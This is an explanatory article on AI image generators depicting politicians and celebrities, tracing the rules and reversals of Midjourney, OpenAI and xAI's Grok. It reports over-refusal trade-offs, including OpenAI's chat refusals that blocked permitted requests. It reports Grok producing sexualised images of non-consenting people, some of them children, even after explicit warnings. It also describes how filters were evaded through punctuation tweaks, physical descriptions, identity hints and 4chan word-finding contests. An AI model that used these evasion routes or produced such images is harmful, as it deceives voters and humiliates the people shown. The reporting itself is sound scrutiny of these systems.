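# Photorealistic AI images of politicians and celebrities: fakes, company policies and their reversals

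## The first widely shared fakes and Midjourney's changing bans

AI image generators turn a written description, called a prompt, into a new picture. Since 2022 the public has had access to generators whose results are often photorealistic, meaning that they can pass for photographs. Many can also produce a recognisable likeness of a real person, so almost anyone can make a convincing picture of a politician or celebrity doing something that never happened. Such a picture is a kind of deepfake, the general word for AI-made or AI-altered media that show a real person in an invented event. The companies that run generators have set rules for depicting public figures, and several have since tightened or loosened them. Midjourney, a small company based near San Francisco, changed its rules early and repeatedly, partly because its users made the first such fakes to reach a mass audience.

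### How a generator produces a likeness

Most current image generators are diffusion models. They start from random visual noise and remove it step by step until a picture emerges, as DFRLab explained in *The evolving role of AI-generated media in shaping disinformation campaigns* (2025). The prompt steers that process. Developers train the model on very large numbers of captioned photographs, from which it learns to match words with what they depict. Captions on news photographs of a president usually include the president's name, so the model links the name with the face. Famous people tend to come out best because the web holds so many captioned photographs of them.

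These links are less exact than dictionary definitions. When AlgorithmWatch tested several generators for *Image Generators Are Trying to Hide Their Biases*, Midjourney drew Lenin from a prompt whose most specific detail was a Russian-sounding name.

Many generators also let users upload a photograph and will alter it or move its subject into a new scene, even if the model's training data included no pictures of that person. More skilled users can fine-tune a model by training it further on a small collection of pictures of one person.

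Fakes of public figures do several kinds of harm. A picture of a candidate in handcuffs or in a hospital bed can deceive voters. A picture can also ruin someone's reputation by showing them with a criminal. In February 2026, SpaceDaily reported that NewsGuard, a company that monitors misinformation, had used AI tools to make realistic images of the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein with Emmanuel Macron, Keir Starmer and other leaders. Sexual fakes humiliate the people in them, most often women. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that Elon Musk's company xAI was still hosting such images months after pledging to act. Once everyone knows that convincing fakes exist, a politician can also dismiss a damaging real photograph as fake.

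### Donald Trump's arrest and the pope's white coat

In March 2023 Donald Trump, then a former president, announced that he expected to be arrested in a case about hush money paid to the adult film star Stormy Daniels. Eliot Higgins, the founder of the investigative group Bellingcat, used Midjourney to depict the expected arrest, with police officers chasing Trump and wrestling him to the ground. He posted the pictures on Twitter (now X) and said in the post that he had made them. Other accounts copied them, often without that disclosure, and they spread quickly. Reuters published a fact-check on 21 March. Close inspection revealed malformed hands and smeared faces, but it was easier to check the news, because such an arrest would have led broadcasts around the world and no news organisation had reported one.

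A few days later Pablo Xavier, a construction worker from the Chicago area, used Midjourney to make an image of Pope Francis in a long white puffer coat. He shared it in online groups devoted to AI art, where people understood that it was AI-generated. Copies then reached Twitter without explanation, and many people took the picture for a photograph. It also had flaws, including a hand that did not properly grip a cup. Journalists soon traced the picture to Xavier.

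Neither man seems to have set out to fool the public. The arrest pictures were first posted with an honest caption, and the coat picture was first shared among people who knew it was fake, but copies of both spread without that context. The two fakes were believable for different reasons. The public had been told to expect Trump's arrest that week, so the pictures fitted a true story, but the event was also important enough that people checked. The pope's coat was odd but harmless, so people had little reason to doubt it. The lack of news coverage did not expose the fake either, since newspapers do not normally report what a pope wears on a walk.

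A later case shows how an image can lose its caption. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (2024), a non-profit that campaigns against online hate and misinformation, tracked an AI picture of Trump at a cookout that had appeared on X in August 2023. The account that seems to have posted it first was a parody, but it disclosed this only in its profile, not in its name. Users added a fact-checking note to one copy of the picture. Other copies had no note, and one of them drew 369,500 views, although X had said that a note on one image would automatically appear on matching images.

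### Midjourney's rules before the 2024 election

Midjourney stopped offering free trials shortly after the arrest pictures and the pope's coat went viral. Users then had to pay at least $10 a month, according to Gadget Blog's *Midjourney is creating Donald Trump pictures when asked for images*. The company blamed "extraordinary demand and trial abuse", as quoted in PetaPixel's *Midjourney Bans AI Images of Chinese President Xi Jinping*, so the timing suggests but doesn't prove a connection with the fakes. A fee discourages throwaway accounts but doesn't limit what paying customers depict.

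Midjourney had already blocked pictures of the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, in 2022, though the block became widely known only when the *Washington Post* reported it in March 2023. When PetaPixel tested the block, Midjourney produced a photorealistic portrait of Joe Biden surrounded by Disney characters. The same request with Xi's name returned a notice that the phrase was banned and a warning that anyone who circumvented the filter might lose access.

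David Holz, Midjourney's founder and chief executive, defended the decision on Discord, the chat platform where most customers then used the generator. "We just want to minimize drama," he wrote. He argued that political satire could endanger people in China who used the service, and that their access to it mattered more than other people's freedom to mock Xi. Some customers objected that only Xi was protected, while fakes of Biden and Trump were everywhere. Their complaint was hard to answer on principle, because a company that protects leaders for punishing satire gives the most protection to those who punish it most severely and leaves elected leaders unprotected.

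Midjourney's broader rule for public figures banned "misleading public figures/events portrayals" and pictures with the "potential to mislead", according to a warning quoted by Boucher (2023), who makes books with AI. In April 2023 he could make as much mock news footage as he liked of Trump running wild in a courtroom, but by July the same prompt produced a ban notice, as did prompts for Biden in a hospital gown. Midjourney had not announced the change. Its filter was probably reacting to certain combinations of words rather than to the names alone, because harmless pictures of both men remained possible until March 2024.

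Boucher thought the rule made no sense. He argued that a generator exists to depict events that never happened, so every picture it makes could mislead, and that a filter cannot tell legitimate satire from deception. His argument is stronger against a rule about what pictures show than against one about how customers use them. The same image can be used as a joke or to commit fraud, and a company can reasonably forbid customers to pass it off as real. Such a rule is hard to enforce, though, because the generator's operator sees the picture being made but usually does not see how it is used afterward.

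Midjourney enforced its rules unevenly in this period. In May 2023 a user named Brown said Midjourney had banned him for a series of realistic pictures of politicians cheating on their wives, which he had presented as a warning about blackmail, according to Futurism. Yet the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *AI image tool Midjourney is being used to generate conspiratorial and racist images* described pictures that plainly broke the rules, including fabricated scenes of George Floyd committing crimes. Midjourney's staff could see all those prompts, and the company said it had 68 "moderators and guides" as well as an automated moderator.

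### The block on Biden and Trump

In February 2024 Holz told customers that Midjourney was close to banning pictures of Biden and Trump for the next twelve months. "I know it's fun to make Trump pictures — I make Trump pictures," he said, according to Engadget's *Midjourney might ban Biden and Trump images this election season*, but he thought it better to pull back during the election. He added that the company would probably not announce a ban publicly, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Boucher.

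Outside pressure grew in early March, when the Center for Countering Digital Hate published its first test of election fakes. Its researchers had tried 40 prompts on Midjourney and three competing tools, half of them about Biden or Trump in compromising situations and half about voting. If a plain request failed or gave a poor picture, they reworded it up to five times. They counted an image only if at least two of three assessors found it realistic and misleading. Midjourney produced such images for 13 of the 20 prompts about the candidates (65%). That figure shows what a persistent user, such as a propagandist, can get from the tool, but it overstates the danger from casual requests.

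When Associated Press journalists asked Midjourney for a picture of Trump and Biden shaking hands at the beach on 13 March, the day the block began, they received a "Banned Prompt Detected" warning, as O'Brien reported in *AI image-generator Midjourney blocks images of Biden and Trump as election looms* (2024). A second attempt set off an "abuse alert". Days earlier, customers had been making pictures of Biden eating ice cream. Holz described the measure as temporary but did not explain its terms, and some customers complained that Midjourney had not told them about it.

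Holz's reasons were mostly practical. He said he did not care much about political speech, which was not what Midjourney was for, and he did not want to spend all his time policing it. The company listed just 11 employees on its website. Refusing all requests for images of the two men takes far less work than judging each image, and that probably explains the form of the block better than any theory about elections does. Holz also doubted that the block would achieve much. People determined to make deepfakes would turn to tools fine-tuned on specific individuals, which would "work better than our systems", O'Brien quoted him as saying. Anyone scared of fake images in 2024 would "have a hard 2028", he said, because he predicted that every presidential candidate would by then have a realistic deepfake chatbot delivering simulated talking points.

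The Center for Countering Digital Hate tested the block that spring and published the results in June as *Fake Image Factories II* (2024). Its researchers asked Midjourney and ChatGPT for misleading pictures of six politicians: Biden, Trump, Olaf Scholz, Donald Tusk, Emmanuel Macron and Ursula von der Leyen. The Center's *AI election misinformation* (2024) reports that Midjourney produced them in 40% of all tests and in 50% of those about Biden and Trump, compared with 3.3% overall for ChatGPT. The fakes included pictures of Biden under arrest and Macron in hospital.

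The Center's announcement of these results gives percentages but not the number of prompts. A rate of 3.3% requires at least 30 tests per tool. The true number could be much higher, but if the set was small, a few prompts would change the result by several points. Even so, Midjourney's failure rate for the two candidates fell only from 65% before the block to 50% after it, a modest improvement if the two sets of prompts were equally hard. Its overall rate was 40%, so it must have failed less often on the four Europeans, whom the block did not cover, than on the two Americans, whom it did. The model may have drawn the Americans better because it learned from more photographs of them.

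### Why blocking names leaks

A blocklist makes an image generator refuse prompts that contain certain names or words. But the model has also learned to connect a famous face with an office, a physical description, and perhaps a family member or a well-known event. Whoever writes the list has to anticipate all of these, along with every variant spelling. The Center for Countering Digital Hate got past Midjourney's block in some cases by making a trivial change to the punctuation, and in others by describing a candidate's appearance.

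Midjourney had evidently tried to block more than the names. The day after the block appeared, PetaPixel reported in *Midjourney Bans AI Images of Trump and Biden Ahead of Election* that it had referred to the two men by their presidential numbers and still received a ban notice. But the block also failed for people who were not trying to evade it. In July, Engadget's journalists asked for a picture of the president of the United States, with no name or number, and Midjourney returned four images of Trump, who was not in office at the time, as PetaPixel described in *AI Image Generator Midjourney Thinks Donald Trump is President* (2024). DIYPhotography's *Midjourney thinks Donald Trump is still the US president* suggests that this happened because the generator had been built while he was president.

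Adding more words to the list closes such gaps but also blocks harmless requests. If Midjourney had blocked the word "president", it would have refused many innocent pictures. The alternative is an output classifier, a second model that checks the finished image for forbidden faces before the user sees it. OpenAI combined several kinds of checks in DALL·E 3, where the same request produced men who resembled nobody in particular. In its published rules, Midjourney describes automatic blocks on text and uploaded images and asks users to report bad results.

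### What Midjourney allows in 2026

Midjourney's *Community Guidelines* contain no general ban on depicting public figures. The company forbids pictures that someone could use to hurt a real person, for instance through harassment or defamation, whether or not that person is famous. It also forbids offensive or inflammatory images of celebrities and public figures, as it did in an older version of its rules. Customers may not make images for political campaigns, to influence an election or to spread disinformation, and they may not deliberately mislead recipients about an image's origin. For the Editor, a tool for altering existing images, the company threatens suspension without a refund and promises especially strict action over sexualised pictures of real people. ConductAtlas, which archives companies' terms, captured these guidelines on 11 September 2026 and had recorded no change by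 21 October.

The written rules therefore allow a plain, unflattering but truthful-looking portrait of a senator and prohibit a fake arrest photograph meant to sway voters. Most of the prohibitions depend on the customer's intent or the picture's possible effects, which a filter cannot detect.

It is unclear whether Midjourney ever lifted its "temporary" block on Biden and Trump. Its guidelines don't mention either man, but this is weak evidence because the company never wrote the block into them. Midjourney also tells customers that it blocks some inputs automatically and that a prompt which gets through may still break the rules, so the filter and the written policy can differ in both directions. Holz spoke of twelve months and a single election, which would imply that the block ended by early 2025, but Midjourney has published no statement that it did. Outside tests have not settled the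 question either. Columbia Journalism Review's *Cuomo Deepfaked Himself. You Can Too* (2025) compared how six generators treat public figures but gave no result for Midjourney. Even a test of Midjourney would only show what it blocked that day, and refusals can change from week to week. Greene, Norton and Shapiro (2025) sent prompts about political figures to other generators throughout the last months of the 2024 campaign and found that almost none were refused every week.

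## OpenAI's change from blocking public figures to allowing them

OpenAI released the image generator DALL·E 3 in ChatGPT in October 2023 and tried to stop it from depicting any public figure. Midjourney relied mainly on a word filter, whereas OpenAI checked each request, rewrote it and then checked the finished image. In March 2025 OpenAI dropped the general block and let people request images of almost any adult public figure by name, unless that person had objected.

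### DALL·E 3's five safeguards

When people used DALL·E 3 in ChatGPT, the language model GPT-4 turned their requests into detailed prompts. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), an account of the model's risks and safety tests, describes five safeguards in this process. ChatGPT could refuse a request outright. Classifiers, which are models that sort text or images into categories, looked for messages that broke OpenAI's rules and triggered a refusal. Blocklists caught particular words and names. ChatGPT then rewrote the remaining requests to improve the pictures and to remove the names of public figures. Finally, an output classifier checked the finished image.

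In a prompt for "Kim Jong-un on a beach in Hawaii", wearing a floral shirt and playing the ukulele, ChatGPT replaced the North Korean leader's name with "A political leader" but kept the shirt and the ukulele. It also changed LeBron James to "a professional basketball player" and Nelson Mandela to "a well-respected elderly black politician". The user still got a picture, but not the one requested. The Decoder's *Prompt transformation makes ChatGPT OpenAI's covert moderator for DALL-E 3* called this "essentially a stealth moderation system".

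Removing names from prompts did not always keep public figures out of the images. An early version of DALL·E 3 sometimes drew real celebrities in response to phrases as vague as "a famous pop-star", and red teamers, whom OpenAI had asked to try to break its rules, got images of public figures by hinting at their identities. In a trial with more than 100,000 requests, about 3,500 images contained a public figure. OpenAI responded by adding ChatGPT refusals, a longer blocklist of names and the output classifier for famous faces.

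### What OpenAI's tests measured

OpenAI then ran two tests. In one, GPT-4 wrote 500 prompts for pictures of public figures. Software picked out the images with faces, a version of GPT-4 that could read images tried to identify the faces, and people reviewed the results. Public figures appeared in 2.5% of the early version's images and in none of the launch version's.

The drop from 2.5% to zero is smaller than "down to zero" suggests, because 2.5% of 500 images is only about a dozen. The starting rate is also strangely low for a model that, in OpenAI's words, "could reliably generate images of public figures". Most likely the early version already rewrote many of the prompts, so the test measured what the later safeguards added, not what the model would do without any. A true rate of up to about 0.6% would also be consistent with finding zero in 500 images.

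The other test used 500 harder prompts, taken from the trial because they seemed likely to produce a famous face. About 0.7% of them did. ChatGPT refused 33.8%, the image component (for instance the output classifier) stopped another 29.0%, and the remaining 36.5% or so produced pictures of nobody famous. About one in fifty of the prompts that produced a picture therefore produced a public figure, but nearly two-thirds of all the prompts were blocked. These prompts came from ordinary use and asked for public figures less explicitly than the synthetic ones, so some of the people refused may not have wanted a celebrity, though OpenAI did not report how many.

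An outside test also found the block effective. In the Center for Countering Digital Hate's March 2024 election test, ChatGPT Plus was the only one of the four tools whose rules barred images of politicians. ChatGPT Plus and Microsoft's Image Creator blocked every prompt about the candidates, Global News reported. Both still made misleading images about voting, a category that included prompts for pictures of ballots in the trash. Banning images of public figures protects those people but does little to prevent election hoaxes that don't depict them.

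OpenAI (2024) estimated that in the month before the US presidential election, ChatGPT rejected more than 250,000 requests for images of Donald Trump, Kamala Harris, JD Vance, Joe Biden and Tim Walz. The company presented this as a success in preventing deepfakes. But the figure includes all rejected requests, whether for forged evidence or a birthday card, so it is just as good a measure of how much harmless use the block prevented.

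Refusal counts can also understate how much a generator blocks. Hoag, Modas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Intellectual Property Guardrails of Generative Image Models*, tested 14 generators, including DALL·E 3, on celebrities, fictional characters and logos. Celebrities had the second-lowest refusal rate of the five categories but by far the lowest rate of recognisable pictures. Out of 56 attempts to depict the actor Daniel Craig, the generators refused 7 and produced a recognisable picture in 19. The other 30 pictures were not recognisable as him. Some generators may quietly rewrite prompts, as ChatGPT did, or may draw faces badly. The software that judged the pictures was right only 67.7% of the time on a separate set of images.

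### The Taylor Swift fakes and the same model in another product

In late January 2024, sexual AI images of the singer Taylor Swift spread across X. One stayed up for 17 hours and drew more than 45 million views, and X temporarily blocked searches for her name. According to The Star's *Taylor Swift deepfakes originated from AI challenge, report says* (2024), Graphika, a company that analyses social networks, traced the images to the forum 4chan. For weeks, users there had held daily competitions to find words that would get past the filters of image generators, including Microsoft Designer and DALL·E. Swift was not their most frequent target, and they also made images of Billie Eilish, Ariana Grande and Emma Watson.

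404 Media's *Microsoft Closes Loophole That Created AI Porn of Taylor Swift* traced the viral pictures of Swift to 4chan and to a Telegram channel where people used Microsoft's Designer to make images of celebrities. Designer ran partly on DALL·E 3 technology. After 404 Media's reporting, Microsoft tightened its filters "out of extreme caution", according to GeekWire, but maintained that the origin of the images was unclear. The evidence points strongly to Designer but doesn't prove that any particular viral picture was made with it.

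If Designer did make them, it did so without some of OpenAI's safeguards. OpenAI had filtered the most explicit pictures out of DALL·E 3's training data, which affected every product that used the model. But OpenAI told GeekWire that it had put the refusal of named public figures into its own products, ChatGPT and the interface it sells to developers, so Microsoft had to build its own equivalent. Shane Jones, a Microsoft engineer who had urged OpenAI to withdraw DALL·E 3 the month before, blamed the model for the "core issue" but thought ChatGPT's users were safe from many of the bad results because the two companies had added different safeguards (O'Brien, 2024, *Microsoft whistleblower sounds alarm on offensive, harmful imagery*). Both companies denied that the technique Jones had found got past their filters.

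The 0% and 0.7% results from testing DALL·E 3 in ChatGPT therefore apply to ChatGPT, and give little idea of what another company's customers can get from the same model.

### The GPT-4o policy

On 25 March 2025 OpenAI replaced DALL·E 3 in ChatGPT with an image generator built into GPT-4o, its main chatbot model at the time. GPT-4o generates images autoregressively, unlike a diffusion model. It predicts each piece of an image from the pieces before it, much as a language model produces words. It could also transform uploaded photographs, and its results could be photorealistic.

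OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) set out the new rules. "At launch, we are not blocking the capability to generate adult public figures," the company wrote. It would treat them like any other adult in an uploaded photograph. ChatGPT would still try to block erotic and hateful pictures, certain violent ones, instructions for crimes, and photorealistic images of public figures under 18. Public figures could opt out of appearing at all. The software developer Simon Willison called the policy "much more permissive" than the one for DALL·E.

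Several layers of checking remained. The chatbot could refuse, classifiers could block a prompt, and a model trained to reason about OpenAI's policies examined the finished image. But checking became harder, because identifying harmful uses of a famous face requires interpreting the scene, not just recognising the face. OpenAI conceded that people might find ways to bully someone that only the victim would recognise.

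Political fakes pose a similar problem, since a picture can be false and damaging without being violent, sexual or hateful. In April 2025, during Canada's federal election campaign, reporters at the public broadcaster CBC News got ChatGPT to make fake images of the party leaders Mark Carney and Pierre Poilievre in friendly scenes with criminals and controversial political figures. The result does not show how often an ordinary user would succeed in making such images.

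OpenAI's *Creating images and videos in line with our policies* (2025) forbids users from misleading others with the company's tools or hiding that a picture is AI-made. It also forbids them from editing an image of any real person without that person's explicit consent, yet it lets them request a public figure by name. So a user needs a senator's permission to put her photograph into a new scene, but not to have ChatGPT generate a picture of her there without a photograph, even though the results could look much the same.

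### The trade-off between safety and refusals

OpenAI tested the new system on prompts from human red teamers, prompts written by software, and prompts meant to resemble everyday use. It reported the share of cases in which the system did not produce a forbidden image and the share in which it did not over-refuse, meaning refuse something the rules allow. OpenAI calculated both scores first with only the prompt and image filters on, and then with the chatbot's own refusals as well.

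| Prompts | Safe output: filters only | Safe output: with chat refusals | No over-refusal: filters only | No over-refusal: with chat refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human red teamers | 0.955 | 0.971 | 0.941 | 0.856 |
| Automated red teaming | 0.969 | 0.975 | 0.899 | 0.830 |
| Everyday scenarios | 0.929 | 0.932 | 0.996 | 0.993 |

On the human red teamers' prompts, chat refusals cut the rate of forbidden images from 4.5% to 2.9% but raised the rate of wrongful refusals from 5.9% to 14.4%. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how bad the prevented images were, which the scores do not measure. On everyday prompts, chat refusals changed both rates very little, so the large increase in wrongful refusals seems to apply mainly to requests near the edge of the rules.

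These scores combine all of OpenAI's policy areas, including weapons and graphic violence, and the addendum has no separate result for public figures. The closest result is for erotic content, where chat refusals raised the safety score on human-written prompts from 0.971 to 0.979 and lowered the other score from 0.912 to 0.884. Comparing the new scores with the 2023 ones also wouldn't show whether OpenAI became better at preventing fakes, because a realistic picture of a president eating ice cream counted as a failure under the old rule, and refusing to make it counts as one now.

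### Joanne Jang's case and its critics

Joanne Jang, who led work on model behaviour at OpenAI, defended the change in the week of the launch. In *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* (2025), she described a shift from "blanket refusals in sensitive areas" to a more precise approach aimed at preventing real-world harm.

As part of her case, she wrote that public figures are tricky because the lines blur between news, satire and the interests of the person in the picture. OpenAI's addendum also listed educational, historical, satirical and political speech as uses that the old block had prevented. This is a serious argument, since mocking the powerful is a large part of what free speech is for, and a block on names stops satire as well as hoaxes. It is a weaker argument for photorealism, because a cartoon can mock a president without anyone taking it for evidence. OpenAI could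 have allowed drawings while still blocking lifelike pictures. BGR objected to how easily ChatGPT would now make such deepfakes.

Jang also wanted the rules to apply equally to everyone, "regardless of their 'status'". OpenAI did not want to decide who was "important enough" to protect, so it let anyone its models could depict opt out. That avoids the favouritism of Midjourney's block on Xi Jinping. In practice, however, the opt-out favours people who know that the list exists and suspect that the model can depict them. Two weeks after the launch, Kieran Lindsay of the University of Technology Sydney (UTS) wrote in a UTS commentary (2025) that Australian politicians seemed to have decided against opting out "or are unaware of" the possibility. A town councillor with a few hundred photographs online has no agent to watch for such things, as a film star does, and may learn what the model can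 do only when a fake appears.

Jang's most original point was that a harmful image has a victim and may make the news, while nobody notices the joke, lesson or campaign poster that a filter prevented. She mentioned the phrase "invisible graveyards" for such losses, though she found it too morbid. She thought small everyday pleasures should not have to be justified against hypothetical worst cases. The bias she described is real, and the 250,000 refusals before the 2024 election suggest that the losses were not trivial. But the user gets the benefit, while the person in the picture, who was never asked, bears the risk. By September 2026 people were making more than 3 billion images a week with OpenAI's tools, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026). That is a great deal of everyday value, but if one image in a million seriously wronged somebody, there would be 3,000 victims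 a week.

Finally, Jang argued that "AI lab employees should not be the arbiters" of what people may create. Her examples included earlier refusals to make a person in a picture look heavier or more Asian, which had implied that being either was offensive. Yet OpenAI still decided what counts as hateful or harmful, among other things. It also chose to allow images of people by default, and that default applies to the many people who never hear of the opt-out list.

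Some observers doubted that these were OpenAI's real reasons. The Decoder's *OpenAI outlines new image generation rules for ChatGPT* suggested that there was "likely more to the story", pointing to xAI's Grok 3, which had almost no restrictions on images, and to political pressure on American AI companies to moderate less. UTS noted that the Republican congressman Jim Jordan had recently asked companies for correspondence that might show the Biden administration pressing them to censor AI products. The timing is consistent with both explanations, but no published evidence shows how much either influenced OpenAI. A commercial motive would be a reason to doubt that the policy would last once it became bad for business, though it would not make Jang's arguments wrong.

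### Opting out in practice

OpenAI does not appear to have published how many people have joined the opt-out list, how quickly it acts on their requests or how often the block works. The block cannot work perfectly, because ChatGPT has to recognise each person who opted out in a prompt or a picture, as DALL·E 3's blocklists and classifiers had to do for all public figures. Hints and descriptions got past the old block and can presumably get past the new one.

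Sora 2, the video app OpenAI released at the end of September 2025, put the opt-out approach under much greater strain. Users made fake videos of celebrities and of dead people, including Princess Diana, John F. Kennedy and Malcolm X. Dead people cannot opt out themselves, but in California their heirs own the rights to their likeness for 70 years, according to Michigan Public (2025). Martin Luther King Jr.'s daughter Bernice wrote that many of the AI depictions of her father "never rose to the level of free speech", Fortune (2025) reported. Two large talent agencies opted their clients out, and one, United Talent Agency, called the app "exploitation, not innovation". Tom's Guide reported that the actor Bryan Cranston's likeness appeared in Sora 2 even though he was opted out.

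OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced within days of the release that rights holders would have to opt in before Sora used a likeness. OpenAI's safety page for Sora later promised measures to block public figures unless they had joined a feature that lets people control who uses their face and voice. eWeek's *OpenAI’s Sora 2 Will Not Recreate Your Copyrighted Character* pointed out that OpenAI had itself complained of the "significant implementation challenges" of opt-outs when governments considered them for AI training data. Jang's arguments about satire, equal treatment and unseen losses apply equally to video and still pictures, so they cannot explain why OpenAI reversed its policy on only one of them. Video fakes may be more persuasive, but Hollywood's agencies and unions had also complained loudly, and OpenAI needed their goodwill.

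## Grok's permissive rules and the question of liability

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had no general block on public figures to lift. When its chatbot Grok gained an image generator in August 2024, Midjourney was blocking pictures of Biden and Trump, and OpenAI was trying to block public figures altogether. Grok let paying subscribers of X, Musk's social network, make lifelike pictures of politicians and post them at once.

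### What Grok would draw in 2024

Grok's pictures came from Flux, an open-source model by the German startup Black Forest Labs, according to GZERO Media's *What the Grok is going on?*. The Guardian's *Grok doesn’t reject prompts depicting violent and explicit content* described images of Donald Trump flying a plane into the World Trade Center, and of Taylor Swift, Kamala Harris and the congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez in lingerie. ChatGPT and similar tools had blocked such pictures under their rules on misinformation and abuse.

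Grok did refuse some requests. When a journalist at Fortune (2024) asked several times for a nude picture of Swift, Grok always returned a modest, clothed one. "Kamala Harris as a Nazi" produced Harris in a pantsuit and pearls, and a request for Harris in handcuffs failed. But Grok made pictures of Barack Obama in a coffin and of Joe Biden kneeling before Trump. No obvious principle forbids the handcuffs but permits the coffin, and xAI had not published its exact content rules. These were one person's attempts, but they suggest an inconsistent filter more than a considered policy.

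Musk defended Grok as the pictures spread, posting "Grok is the most fun AI in the world!", according to The Edge Malaysia (2024). Rosenfield, a columnist for The Free Press, urged readers to welcome the "weird deepfake images", including a glamorous maternity shoot in which Trump cradles the belly of a heavily pregnant Harris. The best argument for a permissive generator is that much of what people make with it is, like that picture, too absurd to deceive anyone. But the same generator also makes believable pictures. GZERO Media granted that images of Trump and Harris eating ice cream in their bathing suits were obvious fakes, but worried about fakes that would be harder to detect.

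### What the policy says about real people

xAI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2025), in force from January of that year, let customers use the service "as you see fit" as long as they obeyed the law and harmed nobody. It ruled out "depicting likenesses of persons in a pornographic manner", defaming people, and violating their privacy or their right to publicity, which is the right to control commercial use of one's name and face. It also told customers not to mislead people "as to the nature and source of Outputs, including images".

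The current version is longer and stricter. SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026 and renamed it SpaceX Super Intelligence in October, so the document is now SpaceXSI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026). It no longer includes the words "as you see fit", and it now forbids "undressing or nudifying real persons" and altering anyone's likeness to show them in "an intimate or sexual context". It also forbids "deceptively impersonating a real person" and "depicting a person in a defamatory manner or portraying them in a false light". In American privacy law, false light means publicity that gives an offensive and misleading impression of someone.

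Read literally, these rules prohibit a fake arrest photograph of a senator if people are meant to believe it. Neither version mentions public figures or elections, or offers an opt-out like OpenAI's. As with Midjourney's guidelines, most of the prohibitions depend on how a customer uses a picture, and Grok's filters determine which pictures it will make.

### Photograph, editor and audience in one place

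On X, users can ask Grok's public account to alter a picture in somebody's post, and the account publicly posts the altered version. Someone who wants to spread a fake made with Midjourney has to write a prompt or find a photograph, save the result and then look for an audience. Fortune (2026) reported that researchers thought Grok's "built-in distribution system" set it apart from other AI bots.

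Public figures are especially vulnerable to this arrangement because they constantly post photographs of themselves and have large followings. Unlike Midjourney, Musk's companies can see how people use the pictures, because they run the image generator, the account that posts the pictures and the social network where they appear.

### December 2025 and January 2026

Grok's image generation and editing features reached all X users in December 2025, according to Virginia's later lawsuit. By then xAI had its own image generator, Aurora. According to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*, Grok typically refused to make nude images but would put the subject of a photograph in revealing clothes. In late December, large numbers of users began asking it to do this to photographs of women. Interest surged after Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini on 31 December. Conger, Freedman and Thompson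 (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, counted more than 4.4 million images from Grok's account in the nine days from then, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before.

Many of the victims were private individuals, and some were children. Others were actresses, musicians and influencers. Jess Asato, a British member of parliament, was also a target.

Three groups estimated the scale:

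| Who counted | Period | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genevieve Oh, deepfake researcher | 24 hours, 5 to 6 January | Analysis of images posted by Grok's account | About 6,700 sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images per hour |
| *New York Times* | 31 December to 8 January | Two AI models sorted 525,000 images; reporters checked a selection | At least 1.8 million sexualised images of women (41% of posts) |
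| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 29 December to 8 January | Random sample of 20,000 images, scaled up | About 3 million sexualised images of men, women or children (65%) |

The Star's *Musk’s Grok AI generated thousands of undressed images per hour on X* (2026) gives Oh's figure as an hourly rate, though some accounts are unclear about this. The rate is equivalent to about 160,000 images a day. The five other leading websites for such material averaged 79 an hour. The *Times* estimate works out to about 200,000 a day, which is the same order of magnitude as Oh's. The gap between 41% and 65% is far too large to be sampling error in a sample of 20,000. It probably comes from different definitions, since the *Times* counted only women and described its figure as conservative, while the Center included anyone in underwear or swimwear. None of the three counts established how many of the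 people shown had consented, or how many were public figures.

Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States began investigations within days, as Conger and colleagues reported. On 8 January X limited image creation through Grok's account to paying users, which greatly reduced the number of pictures but did not stop subscribers from undressing people in images. Malaysia and Indonesia then announced temporary bans. On 14 January, after California's attorney general opened an investigation into xAI, X announced tighter limits.

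### What the January limits cover

X announced two measures that day, according to The Star's *Musk's Grok barred from undressing images after global backlash* (2026). Grok's account on X would no longer edit "images of real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis", even for subscribers. X would also "geoblock" the creation of images of people in "bikinis, underwear, and similar attire", refusing such requests from users in places where these images are illegal.

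Both measures concern clothing and do not restrict, for example, pictures of a prime minister in handcuffs, in a hospital bed or embracing a criminal. Non-sexual fakes of politicians therefore remained available, restricted only by the written rules against defamation and deception.

The measures also left gaps in what they were meant to cover. A week later, Conger and colleagues found that Grok's account mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece bathing suits. Grok's separate app and website still let people make sexual images in private.

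Regulators have moved more slowly than the company. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess the risks their services create. Vergnolle (2026) writes in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* that X filed three annual reports without mentioning Grok. She argues that X should have included Grok because it is either part of X or a related system. The European Commission's investigation was still open when she wrote on 3 December 2026. Britain's media regulator, Ofcom (2026), published an update on its own Grok investigation in October.

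An EU ban on AI "nudification" took effect on 2 December, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. It covers realistic depictions of an identifiable person's "intimate parts", or of the person in "sexually explicit activities", without explicit consent, according to the text quoted in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026). That wording probably excludes many of the January bikini pictures and certainly excludes a fake arrest photograph.

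### Later checks and xAI's replies

After X announced its limits, nine Reuters reporters gave Grok prompts to test whether and when it would still make sexualised images of people who had not consented. Some prompts said outright that the subject did not consent, was vulnerable or would be humiliated. Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk's Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026), published on 3 February, reported that the chatbot sometimes complied anyway, although Grok's public account on X was no longer producing the earlier flood of images. The limits therefore seem to have worked on the public account, but the chatbot could still produce such images. Its failures are harder to excuse because the warnings were explicit. The test is weaker evidence of how often ordinary users succeeded.

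xAI did not address Reuters' detailed questions. It repeatedly sent a stock reply, "Legacy Media Lies", according to The Independent.

In June 2026, the magazine WIRED examined what Grok's service was already hosting. It found sexualised deepfakes of famous women and fully explicit videos made with Grok Imagine, the service's image and video tool, according to IBTimes UK. xAI removed links to the material. Some of it may have been made before the introduction of filters that would now block it, so WIRED's findings are stronger evidence of poor removal than of what Grok would generate that month.

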